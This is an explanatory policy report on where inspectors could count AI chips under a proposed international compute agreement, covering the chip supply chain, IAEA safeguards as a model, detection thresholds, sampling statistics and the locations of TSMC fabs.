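# Where to count AI chips under an international compute agreement: fabs, memory lines, packaging plants or data centers

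## How is an AI chip made, and where along the way could it be counted?

An international compute agreement is a proposed kind of treaty under which states would limit, or at least report, the computing power they use for artificial intelligence. These proposals focus on hardware because chips are physical objects made in a small number of very expensive factories, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms almost for free. An AI chip is a processor package built for AI work, usually one or more logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculation) joined to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Inspectors could count these chips or their parts at the fabs (factories that make chips on silicon wafers), the lines that make the memory, the packaging plants that join the dies and memory, or the data centers where finished chips run.

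Treaties have been proposed, but no international compute agreement is in force, and none of the announced outcomes of talks between the United States and China limits the number of AI chips or provides for counting them. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it an "AI Dialogue" but otherwise matches. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation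 and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. At the start of December, a fourth meeting of the year was days away, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

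### From blank wafer to running server

A logic die starts as part of a blank silicon disc twelve inches across. Machines in the fab deposit thin layers on the disc, use light to print patterns on them (lithography), etch away what the patterns leave exposed, and repeat the cycle until the transistors and their wiring are complete. This takes about three months by the industry's rule of thumb, and longer for the most advanced processes. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, though its first fab in Arizona is now producing too.

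In the next step, wafer test, fine probes touch each die on the finished wafer to identify the faulty ones. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate dies. One wafer produces dozens of usable AI dies, depending on their size and on the yield, the share that work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that testing and cutting take one to four weeks.

Meanwhile, memory makers produce HBM, which consists of eight or twelve dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked and wired vertically. The DRAM dies must go through their own fab run before stacking, so HBM also takes months to make. According to CNAS, HBM uses three to four times as many memory wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM. Only three companies supply it in quantity: South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron, which makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan and Japan.

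The logic dies and memory are joined at advanced packaging. Nearly all leading American AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with wiring dense enough to connect them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot reach the density of connections these chips need. If the joining fails, the plant may have to scrap a good die and good memory together, so accurate records from this stage will always show some losses. Final test follows, partly at specialist test houses such as King Yuan Electronics in Taiwan. Testers run each finished package and reject or downgrade the weak ones. Epoch AI estimates that packaging, final assembly and final test take about eight weeks in total.

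By these figures, turning a blank wafer into a finished AI chip takes roughly half a year. Contract manufacturers then mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers. Many of these manufacturers are Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Assembly usually takes weeks. Installation time varies because a server can't run until its data center has power, cooling and network connections. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes an estimate of OpenAI's computing power that allows for a delay between the date Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, records a sale and the date the customer can use the chips.

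China is building a separate supply chain with its own designers, fabs and memory makers, and most public data on components leaves it out.

### Stock and flow

An agreement would need two numbers. The stock is the quantity of chips that exist on a given day, and the flow is the quantity that factories add over a period. For the world as a whole they are connected by simple bookkeeping:

stock today = baseline + chips made since − chips retired or destroyed

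The baseline is the number of chips counted on the day monitoring starts. For a single state, inspectors also add imports and subtract exports. They need both the baseline and the flow, because tracking the flow alone would miss chips the state already owned when it signed, and new production would soon make the baseline out of date.

Even if production stopped growing, chip designers working at the pace of late 2025 would need only about ten months to ship as much AI computing capacity as existed in January 2026. Analysts measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, or 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a figure that The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates to January 2026.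 The company totals in Voronoi's *Ranked* add up to about 4.5 million shipped by five designers in the last quarter of 2025 alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the last two years of shipments would account for a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out, and Epoch AI puts their typical life at three to six years. Errors in the initial count of existing chips would therefore do the most damage in an agreement's first few years, while errors in counting new chips would do more each year.

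Inspectors could count new chips at fabs, memory lines, packaging plants and test houses. Most existing chips are in data centers, and five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. But some chips are in warehouses. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200 chips in late 2025 and made about 250,000 more by early March. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, puts the combined inventory at around 950,000, assuming no sales in between. An H200 has the same calculating speed as an H100, so this inventory amounted to about 6 percent of the world's AI computing power, and a census of data centers would have missed all of it.

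Counts taken at two stages on the same day will also differ even when the reporting is honest. Some of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had left the fab by the end of September 2025 but had not yet received their memory, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* counts their logic wafers as consumed but records no HBM or packaging for them. To match the stages, Epoch AI works backward from the date of sale, assuming that the logic wafer was complete about ten weeks before the sale and that the chip entered packaging about eight weeks before it. These estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of eight to fourteen weeks for logic, and another of its pages uses twelve instead of ten. At the sales rate of late 2025, a two-week error in the logic estimate moves about 700,000 H100-equivalents from one quarter into another. Inspectors could avoid most of this problem if they recorded individual wafers and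 serial numbers instead of receiving only quarterly totals, since they would not have to infer dates from sales.

### What makes a good counting point

Three properties matter most in choosing a stage at which to count chips. The stage should take place at few sites, so that a small team of inspectors can cover them all. A secret site should be hard to hide, because even a perfect count at declared sites (those a state has reported to the inspectors) is of little use if an undeclared one is running. And capacity should be slow to spread to states outside the agreement, or the count will cover a shrinking share of world production.

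Market shares can make the early stages of production look as if they happen at fewer sites than they do. One company making 90 percent of advanced chips can spread that work across several fabs, and CNAS counts five more planned in Arizona after the first. Still, inspectors would deal with only a handful of firms across logic, memory and packaging, and those firms' locations are public.

Fabs look hard to conceal and slow to multiply because they need extremely precise lithography machines and clean rooms where a speck of dust can ruin a chip. CNAS reports that a new fab takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Memory is similar. The HBM fabs that SK Hynix and Micron are now building will not reach mass production before 2027, according to IFP. Packaging has grown much faster. Epoch AI's benchmarks, taken from industry analysts, put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers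 a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much in two years. TSMC was already an experienced incumbent, so this growth doesn't prove that a newcomer in another country could do the same, but it is a reason to doubt that packaging capacity will stay where it is now.

Counts also differ in how reliably they convert into computing power. A count of finished chips converts almost directly if the models are known. Converting a count of wafers requires knowing which product each wafer carries, how many dies fit on it and how many of them work. The same number of memory stacks can also represent different amounts of computing power. IFP calculates that the HBM in 100,000 H200s would be enough for roughly 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which together have about 1.7 times the processing performance of the H200s. Even for finished chips, negotiators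 would have to settle on one scale before they could write down a limit. The Voronoi figures are based on 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. A chip whose 8-bit speed is double its 16-bit speed, like the H100, scores the same on both scales, but a chip with another ratio does not.

The remaining test is how much secret information inspectors' access would expose. TSMC doesn't publish its total packaging capacity, and the HBM makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately, so firms already withhold figures far less detailed than those inspectors would want. Secrecy also makes reliable conversion harder, because an inspector needs a fab's yield to convert a count of wafers into a count of working dies, and yield is among the things the fab's competitors would most like to know. Inspectors in a data center would see few manufacturing secrets, but they might learn who the operator's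 customers are and what work they do there.

### A bottleneck that moves

Every finished chip needs a logic die, memory and a place on a packaging line, so output can't exceed what the scarcest of them allows:

maximum chips = the smallest of (logic supply ÷ logic per chip), (HBM supply ÷ HBM per chip) and (packaging capacity ÷ packaging per chip)

The scarcest stage of production has changed repeatedly, so scarcity alone is a poor guide to where inspectors should count. Epoch AI's component data, which cover Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, show packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. As TSMC added packaging capacity, HBM became the main constraint, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Epoch AI also found that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the chips' component costs over the two years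 covered, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. By May 2026, CNAS described logic wafers and memory as the tightest inputs and quoted SemiAnalysis calling packaging "tight but easing". Even so, a shortage of CoWoS packaging capacity reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

These data are outside estimates. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's published revenue for each process by an assumed price per wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers, which implies about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. The price could plausibly be anywhere from $17,000 to $22,000, which gives a range of about 364,000 to 471,000 wafers. The HBM estimates are less reliable for individual quarters, though the annual totals agree with Micron's and Goldman Sachs's figures for the size of the market.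 The residual is the supply that the four designers did not use, and it can reflect real events as well as error. In the last quarter of 2024 it reached about 38 percent of all HBM, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of American export controls. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that December. Such stockpiles make the formula above less reliable, because a state that has them can keep making chips after its supply of new memory stops.

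Scarcity is also a poor guide to how easy a stage is to verify. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. (Epoch AI's explorer announcement gives a lower CoWoS share, 80 to 85 percent, after capacity had grown.) Counting CoWoS wafers or HBM stacks would therefore have come close to counting AI parts, while most advanced logic wafers were for phone, computer and networking chips. Logic has since become scarcer, and the mix of chips is changing. IFP cites a SemiAnalysis projection that AI will take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

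A treaty would change the pattern of shortages again. There are shortages today because buyers want every chip the industry can make. A binding cap on production would leave spare capacity at one or more stages, and a government that wanted to cheat would look for it.

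## How do nuclear inspectors choose where to measure, and does their method fit chips?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has counted civilian nuclear material for more than half a century, which makes it the obvious model for counting AI chips. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. The rules for this inspection system, which the agency calls safeguards, come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model agreement usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the terms.

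### Strategic points

Inspectors can't track all uranium from the mine to the waste store, so under INFCIRC/153 they measure the flow "at certain strategic points". They concentrate on the stages where a state makes, processes, uses or stores material that could readily go into a weapon, and keep checks elsewhere to a minimum. Mines and ore-processing plants are outside the accounts. Full safeguards begin once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

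The IAEA's inspection effort is uneven, as its ceilings on inspection time show. It may spend up to one-sixth of a person-year on routine inspection of each reactor. At a plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the ceiling is at least one and a half person-years, nine times as much. The agency also uses a unit called the effective kilogram to weight materials by their usefulness for weapons. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For most uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms count as a quarter of an effective kilogram at 5 percent enrichment and as 81 at 90 percent. H100-equivalents weight chips in a similar way, but only by calculating speed.

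The IAEA defines a strategic point as a location that yields the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards when combined with the information from all the other strategic points. Inspectors choose the points by studying the plant's design information, which the state must provide before nuclear material arrives. Once the two sides agree on the points, routine inspectors may visit only those locations and examine the records. This limit protects the operator's secrets, but inspectors may never see the rest of the plant.

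A chip inspectorate that followed the same principle would leave blank wafers and industrial gases out of its full accounts, much as the IAEA leaves out ore. It would start counting where a product becomes specific, or nearly specific, to AI.

### Balancing the account

The IAEA divides nuclear sites into material balance areas. Inspectors must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area, and to determine what is inside it when necessary. An area can be one part of a plant or several sites together. If a step involves commercial secrets, the state can ask for a separate area around it, and inspectors can then concentrate on what goes in and out.

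For each area and each period, the account is

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

where receipts include anything produced inside the area and shipments include recorded losses. Suppose a packaging plant starts a quarter with 10,000 logic dies, receives 50,000 and ships 48,000 inside finished chips. It should have 12,000 left. If inspectors count 11,500, then 500 dies are unaccounted for.

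A gap like this means different things depending on the form of the material. When the material is a powder, liquid or gas, the IAEA expects some gap, because all measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The agency's standard figures for this uncertainty, which date from the 1970s, are 0.2 percent for enrichment plants and 1 percent for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium in a period, 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, enough for several bombs. Someone could remove enough for one bomb and hope that the measurement error would hide it.

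When inspectors count fuel assemblies and other separate, identifiable items, the total should match the records exactly, and they investigate any difference. Finished AI chips can be counted the same way. Each can carry a serial number, so an inspector can ask to see a particular chip. In this respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution.

Earlier in production, where yield is uncertain, a manufacturer could report good dies as scrap and keep them. The IAEA warns of a similar problem at nuclear plants, where operators can falsify entries for waste and discards to set the amount of material unaccounted for at any figure they want, unless inspectors verify the entries. Chip inspectors would therefore have to watch rejected dies being destroyed, or at least test a sample of them.

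Seals and cameras, which the IAEA calls containment and surveillance, save inspectors from repeating their measurements. After verifying a batch, inspectors can seal its container, and if the seal is intact on the next visit, the earlier count remains valid. If the seal is broken, they may have to measure the contents again, though a broken seal doesn't prove that anything is missing. Seals would suit crates of chips in a warehouse. They would be less convenient in a working data center, where technicians open servers to replace failed parts.

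The IAEA also matches each plant's shipments with the receipts that other plants report, including plants in other countries. Chip inspectors could match many such transfers, since a die may leave a fab in Taiwan, go to a packaging plant elsewhere and end up in a server assembled in a third country. The method requires reports from both the sender and the receiver, so inspectors would be unable to match shipments to or from a packaging plant in a state outside the agreement.

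### How large a loss matters, and how soon

To plan their work, inspectors need to know how large a loss they are trying to detect. The IAEA uses a threshold called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for uranium below that level. These amounts differ from critical masses because they allow for losses in manufacturing.

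Inspectors also need a deadline for detecting missing material, so the IAEA estimates how long a state would take to turn each material into metal bomb components if it had already prepared everything else. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, plutonium in spent fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The time allowed for detection should be about the same as the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, though a longer time may be acceptable where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Plants with material that can be converted fastest therefore need the most frequent visits.

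No treaty has set a significant quantity for chips, but the size of a training run gives a way to derive one. Training is the process that creates an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose an agreement forbids unreported runs of 10^27 operations, and a state that wants to cheat is prepared to wait six months. The number of chips it needs is

chips = operations in the run ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds available)

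Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run actually achieves, and 40 percent is the assumption here. At that rate an H100-equivalent performs about 396 trillion useful operations a second. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes roughly 6.2 × 10^21 operations, and the run needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents. The same calculation for other sizes and durations gives:

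| Size of run (operations) | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 10^26 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 | 960,000 | 320,000 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| 10^28 | 9.6 million | 3.2 million | 1.6 million | 800,000 |

The other assumptions also matter, though less than the size of the run. The 160,000 figure rises to about 214,000 at 30 percent utilisation and falls to 128,000 at 50 percent. If the state trains with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, the original figure halves to 80,000. The state needs fewer still if it can secretly use some of its declared chips for part of the work.

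About 1 percent of the world's stock in January 2026 was 160,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2025, the five largest designers were shipping that many in a little over three days. Nvidia's unsold H200s alone would have amounted to almost six significant quantities.

The table also shows where the nuclear method fits chips badly. A state with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb can't build one, but a state with half the chips it planned to use for a training run can train the same model in twice the time. A run of 10^27 operations takes about 960,000 chip-months, in whatever mix of chips and months the state chooses. The IAEA can set its quantities and deadlines separately, but a chip inspectorate can't, because the longer it takes to notice a loss, the smaller the loss it has to be able to detect. If it takes six months, it has to be able to detect the loss of 160,000 chips, and if it takes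 a year, 80,000.

Inspectors would have some extra time because stolen chips are no use until someone has installed them and connected the power. Stolen logic wafers also need memory and around eight weeks of packaging and testing.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If a share *f* of the chips on a list is missing, each random check has a probability of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is still there. The probability that *n* checks will find at least one missing chip is therefore about

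detection probability = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

With 1 percent missing, 300 random checks detect the loss about 95 percent of the time. The IAEA uses a version that works backward from the result it wants:

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items on the list, *β* is the acceptable probability of failing to detect the diversion, and *D* is the number of items a cheat would have to take to reach a significant quantity. For a long list, the two formulas give nearly the same answer. The agency commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the case. If 1 percent of the items are missing, inspectors need about 23, 69 and 230 checks to reach those targets.

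The number of random checks inspectors need depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the number listed. If a state owned 1.6 million H100s and 160,000 were missing, that would be a tenth of them, and about 30 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. If it owned 16 million, the same loss would be 1 percent, and inspectors would need about 300 checks. Both numbers are small for an inspectorate. The IAEA carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University blog post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Most of the effort would probably go into getting to the chips and persuading operators to let inspectors near them.

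The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a fake. If operators replaced the missing chips with dummies and the test caught only half of them, the 300 checks would succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 95. The formula also assumes that every chip on the list is equally likely to be selected. If all the missing chips came from one data center in a hundred and inspectors visited only ten, they would have a 10 percent chance of visiting the right one, however many chips they checked at each. Nuclear operators can also borrow material from another plant for the day of an inspection, which is why the IAEA sometimes inspects several plants at once. Serial numbers would make borrowed chips easy to spot if nobody could forge them.

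The method also starts from a list of the chips an operator has declared. Inspectors can use the list to discover that a declared chip is missing, but they won't find a chip that nobody declared, no matter how many checks they make.

### What Iraq changed

The IAEA learned from Iraq that inspecting declared sites can miss a weapons programme elsewhere. Before 1991, which Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat as a separate stage in the history of safeguards, inspectors concentrated on material at sites that states had declared. Iraq accepted these inspections and still came close to developing nuclear weapons, as Baker (2023) recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. The early system repeatedly failed to find undeclared facilities, in Iraq and elsewhere, although in each case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it had produced a weapon.

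INFCIRC/153 already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including undeclared material, and it let the IAEA request special inspections at locations outside the routine list. But the agency had to consult the state first and needed its agreement to get access. Routine inspectors went to the strategic points, and the accounts there could balance while the state ran a separate programme elsewhere.

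In 1993 the IAEA began a reform, Programme 93+2, which led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to accept. A state with a protocol in force reports on more of its nuclear industry, including its uranium mines and its exports of specialised equipment and materials such as very pure graphite. Inspectors may also visit some places with no nuclear material, such as buildings next to a nuclear plant, and the protocol makes it politically much easier to investigate a suspicious site. Inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. These measures help the IAEA check that a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. If the IAEA is satisfied that it is, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and may do less checking at some declared sites.

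Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system. This is weaker evidence of success than it sounds, because there have been few known attempts to cheat, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record.

An agreement that counted chips only at declared fabs and data centers would leave its inspectors in roughly the same position as the IAEA's before 1991. Baker advises starting with an incomplete system whose powers can expand quickly, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The difficulty is time, because six years passed between the end of the pre-1991 system and the Model Additional Protocol, while chip designers could double the world's stock of AI computing capacity in under a year.

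### Where chips differ from plutonium

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest part of making a bomb. Baker points out that they are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and radioactive. Instruments can identify them through a closed container, and laboratories can measure the isotopes in a particle about a thousandth of a millimetre across, wiped from a surface. An idle AI chip gives off nothing that a detector outside the room could pick up, so chip inspectors would have to rely more on records, seals and intelligence, and a secret store of chips would be harder to find than one of plutonium. A working data center is easier to notice than a warehouse because it uses a lot of electricity.

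An AI chip also fits in one hand, so inspectors watching a chip factory's gate would have to open boxes to count the chips. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use this as an example of one country inspecting another. Counting finished missiles is closer to a chip census than weighing uranium is, but a missile is large enough to fill a truck.

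Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that civilian use is a bigger problem for an AI agreement than for earlier treaties, since sarin has no civilian use while the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. The contrast holds better for chemical weapons than for nuclear ones, because uranium fuels power stations as well as bombs. The IAEA can at least measure enrichment and treat 20 percent as a dividing line, but there is no such line for chips. An H100 that trains a forbidden model is identical to one that designs drugs, so an inspector who only counts chips can't tell whether their owner is obeying the rules.

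An agreement that only limited how many chips each state could have would resemble the later American and Soviet treaties on missile numbers, in which each side reported its weapons and the other side checked. It would also avoid some of the staffing problem that Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe. They put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors could check serial numbers without the help of those engineers, whom they would need to judge whether a model is dangerous.

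If inspectors missed some AI chips in the baseline, the mistake would matter less as those chips aged, as long as the state couldn't secretly replace them. AI chips last only a few years, and newer models overtake them before they fail. By contrast, the main isotope in weapons plutonium has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a few kilograms missing from a 1970s account still matter.

Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips that inspectors need to be able to detect, whereas the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium doesn't shrink in this way. Baker notes that any threshold based on computing power would have to change as AI developers learned to do the same work with fewer operations. If the operations needed for a given capability halved every year, a run that needed 160,000 H100-equivalents at the start would need 80,000 after one year and 20,000 after three. To have a 95 percent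 chance of detecting the loss of 20,000 from a stock of 16 million, inspectors would need about 2,400 random checks, compared with 300 at the start. An inspectorate could probably manage that, but a secret data center with an eighth as many chips is a more serious problem because it would be easier to hide.

### Are fabs the enrichment plants of AI?

Fabs are an attractive counterpart to enrichment plants because both put a common material through a step that very few organisations have mastered. A state could buy silicon at least as easily as natural uranium, but it would struggle to obtain either kind of plant. Both kinds can also make a permitted product and a restricted one. Centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can produce uranium for weapons, and a fab that makes phone processors can make AI dies, so inspectors have to watch for misuse of declared plants as well as for secret plants.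 Fabs may even be the better place to inspect because they are so expensive and take so long to build.

There are two reasons to inspect an enrichment plant: it performs the hardest step, and it can produce material that is ready to be made into bomb components, with only relatively simple steps remaining. In chip production, these reasons apply to different buildings. Fabs make the logic die, which is the hardest step or at least one of the hardest, but a die can't train anything without memory and packaging. If inspectors follow the IAEA's rule and concentrate on material that is ready to use, they should go to packaging plants, test houses, warehouses and data centers. They should go to the fabs, and probably the memory lines too, if they want to guard the step that a cheat would find hardest to reproduce.

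Fab output is also harder to interpret. Inspectors can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, which shows how close the material is to weapons grade. No single measurement of a finished wafer shows how much AI computing power it will provide.

For these reasons, the comparison supports inspecting fabs but not relying on them alone. The IAEA keeps accounts for reactors, fuel factories and storage sites as well as enrichment plants, and compares the accounts with one another.

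Enrichment plants offer a precedent for inspecting a place full of industrial secrets. At centrifuge plants declared to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent, inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice a limited number of times. They look around, measure radiation, take swipe samples from surfaces and check seals, under rules meant to keep them from learning how the centrifuges work. The readings and samples can show whether the plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level without revealing much about the machines. Chip inspectors have no equivalent measurement, so to find out what a fab is making, they would have to examine its wafers or production records, which contain much of what its owner wants to keep secret.

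## What would inspectors learn inside a leading-edge chip factory?

A fab's records show how many wafers it starts, which design each wafer carries and how many of the dies work. With access to those records, inspectors could turn a count of wafers into a fairly exact count of AI logic dies. Outside China, they would have few fabs to visit, most of them owned by TSMC.

### Where the fabs are

TSMC numbers its sites as fabs, and one site can hold several plants. Most of its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer capacity is at Fab 18 in Tainan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. These are names for process generations, and smaller numbers are newer. Most AI dies use these two generations, so most of them probably come from Fab 18. The table combines Tom's Hardware's list with a report on Taichung by TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, and two accounts of TSMC's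 October 2026 investor call, NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* and 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

| TSMC site | Process | Plants running or starting up in 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 18, Tainan | 5 nm, 3 nm | 8 | Two for 3 nm, in the first halves of 2027 and 2028 |
| Fab 20, Hsinchu | 2 nm | 2 | Possibly a third, for 1.4 nm |
| Fab 22, Kaohsiung | 2 nm | 3 | A fourth |
| Fab 21, Phoenix, Arizona | 4 nm | 1 | 3 nm in the third quarter of 2027, 2 nm in 2028 at the earliest, and a fourth plant |
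| Fab 23, Kumamoto, Japan | 3 nm | 0 | One in 2028 |
| Fab 25, Taichung | 1.4 nm | 0 | The first of four in the second half of 2028 |

If these dates hold, TSMC will have about 20 leading-edge plants in six cities by the end of 2028, up from 14 in four. Kumamoto is the least certain. Tom's Hardware describes construction there as stalled, but TSMC said in October that it was on schedule.

Other firms have a few more sites. Tom's Hardware estimates that Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona can make around 40,000 wafers a month on Intel's newest process. Samsung makes advanced logic at Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek in South Korea and has been building a plant at Taylor, Texas. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, plans to make 2-nanometer chips at Chitose, on Hokkaido, from 2027. Elon Musk's proposed Terafab aims for volume production in the second half of 2028, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes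 Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). TSMC is also looking at sites in Texas. In Europe, Intel makes its own processors on a fairly advanced process at Leixlip in Ireland, while the plant TSMC is building in Dresden will make chips no more advanced than 12 nanometers.

Most leading-edge chip factories are in Taiwan, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing could do little at this stage of production unless Taiwan let inspectors in.

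### Do only two or three plants matter?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes chip monitoring as feasible partly because the supply chain is narrow. Its notes claim that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support.

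For TSMC, this count is right for sites but too low for plants. The two sites are Tainan and Phoenix, which is included because its 4-nanometer process is a version of the 5-nanometer one. Tainan has four 5-nanometer plants and Phoenix has one, for a total of five, although TSMC is converting some of that capacity to 3 nanometers.

The claim is also going out of date. In the first quarter of 2026, the 5-nanometer process accounted for 36 percent of TSMC's revenue and the 3-nanometer process for 25 percent. By the third quarter, 周 reports, the 3-nanometer share had risen to 33 percent and the 5-nanometer share had fallen to 28 percent. Those shares cover everything TSMC makes, including phone chips, but AI chips are also moving from 5 to 3 nanometers.

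*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to "dozens" of highly advanced fabs, which is closer to the number of buildings inspectors would have to enter. The IAEA covers more than 1,300 facilities, so even dozens of fabs would be few to inspect by comparison.

### What the records show

A fab's account begins with wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production. Wafers travel in lots of 25 through some 5,000 steps. A plant that starts 25,000 wafers a month and takes three months to finish each one would have about 75,000 unfinished wafers inside at any time, or 3,000 lots. Inspectors could balance the wafer count the way the IAEA balances nuclear material, with wafer starts as receipts and both finished wafers and scrap as shipments. Each lot has its own number, so inspectors could pick lots at random and ask to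 see them.

Inspectors can identify the chips on a wafer from the masks used to print it. A chip's designer sends the fab a file of shapes, and a mask maker turns each layer into a mask, a plate carrying the pattern that the lithography machine prints. Each set of masks prints one design, so if inspectors know which set printed each batch of wafers, they know how many wafers carry AI dies. They could also seal any set that nobody is supposed to use. But a manufacturer could order a duplicate, so inspectors would need to watch the mask makers too.

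At wafer test, a tester records a result for every die, and engineers plot the results on a wafer map to show which dies to discard. On many chips, the tester also blows microscopic fuses to write a permanent number, which can encode the lot, the wafer and the die's position. An inspector could read this number in a data center years later and trace the chip to its wafer. TSMC's old records might help trace chips made before the agreement. A cheat could copy a number or leave it blank. *Silicon Provenance*, from the chip industry's trade association SEMI, describes a stronger version in which cryptographic signatures that outsiders can validate tie the design files and manufacturing records to the finished silicon.

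TSMC runs its six largest Taiwanese fabs through a central system, the TSMC super manufacturing platform, with standard recipes and yield records. Inspectors would find similar records at all six, but whoever controls the system could falsify them all consistently, so inspectors would also need evidence from outside it. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest estimating a plant's maximum output from its floor area and number of lithography machines, and taking sample chips off the line midway through production. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect staff interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, including for checking claims about chip production.

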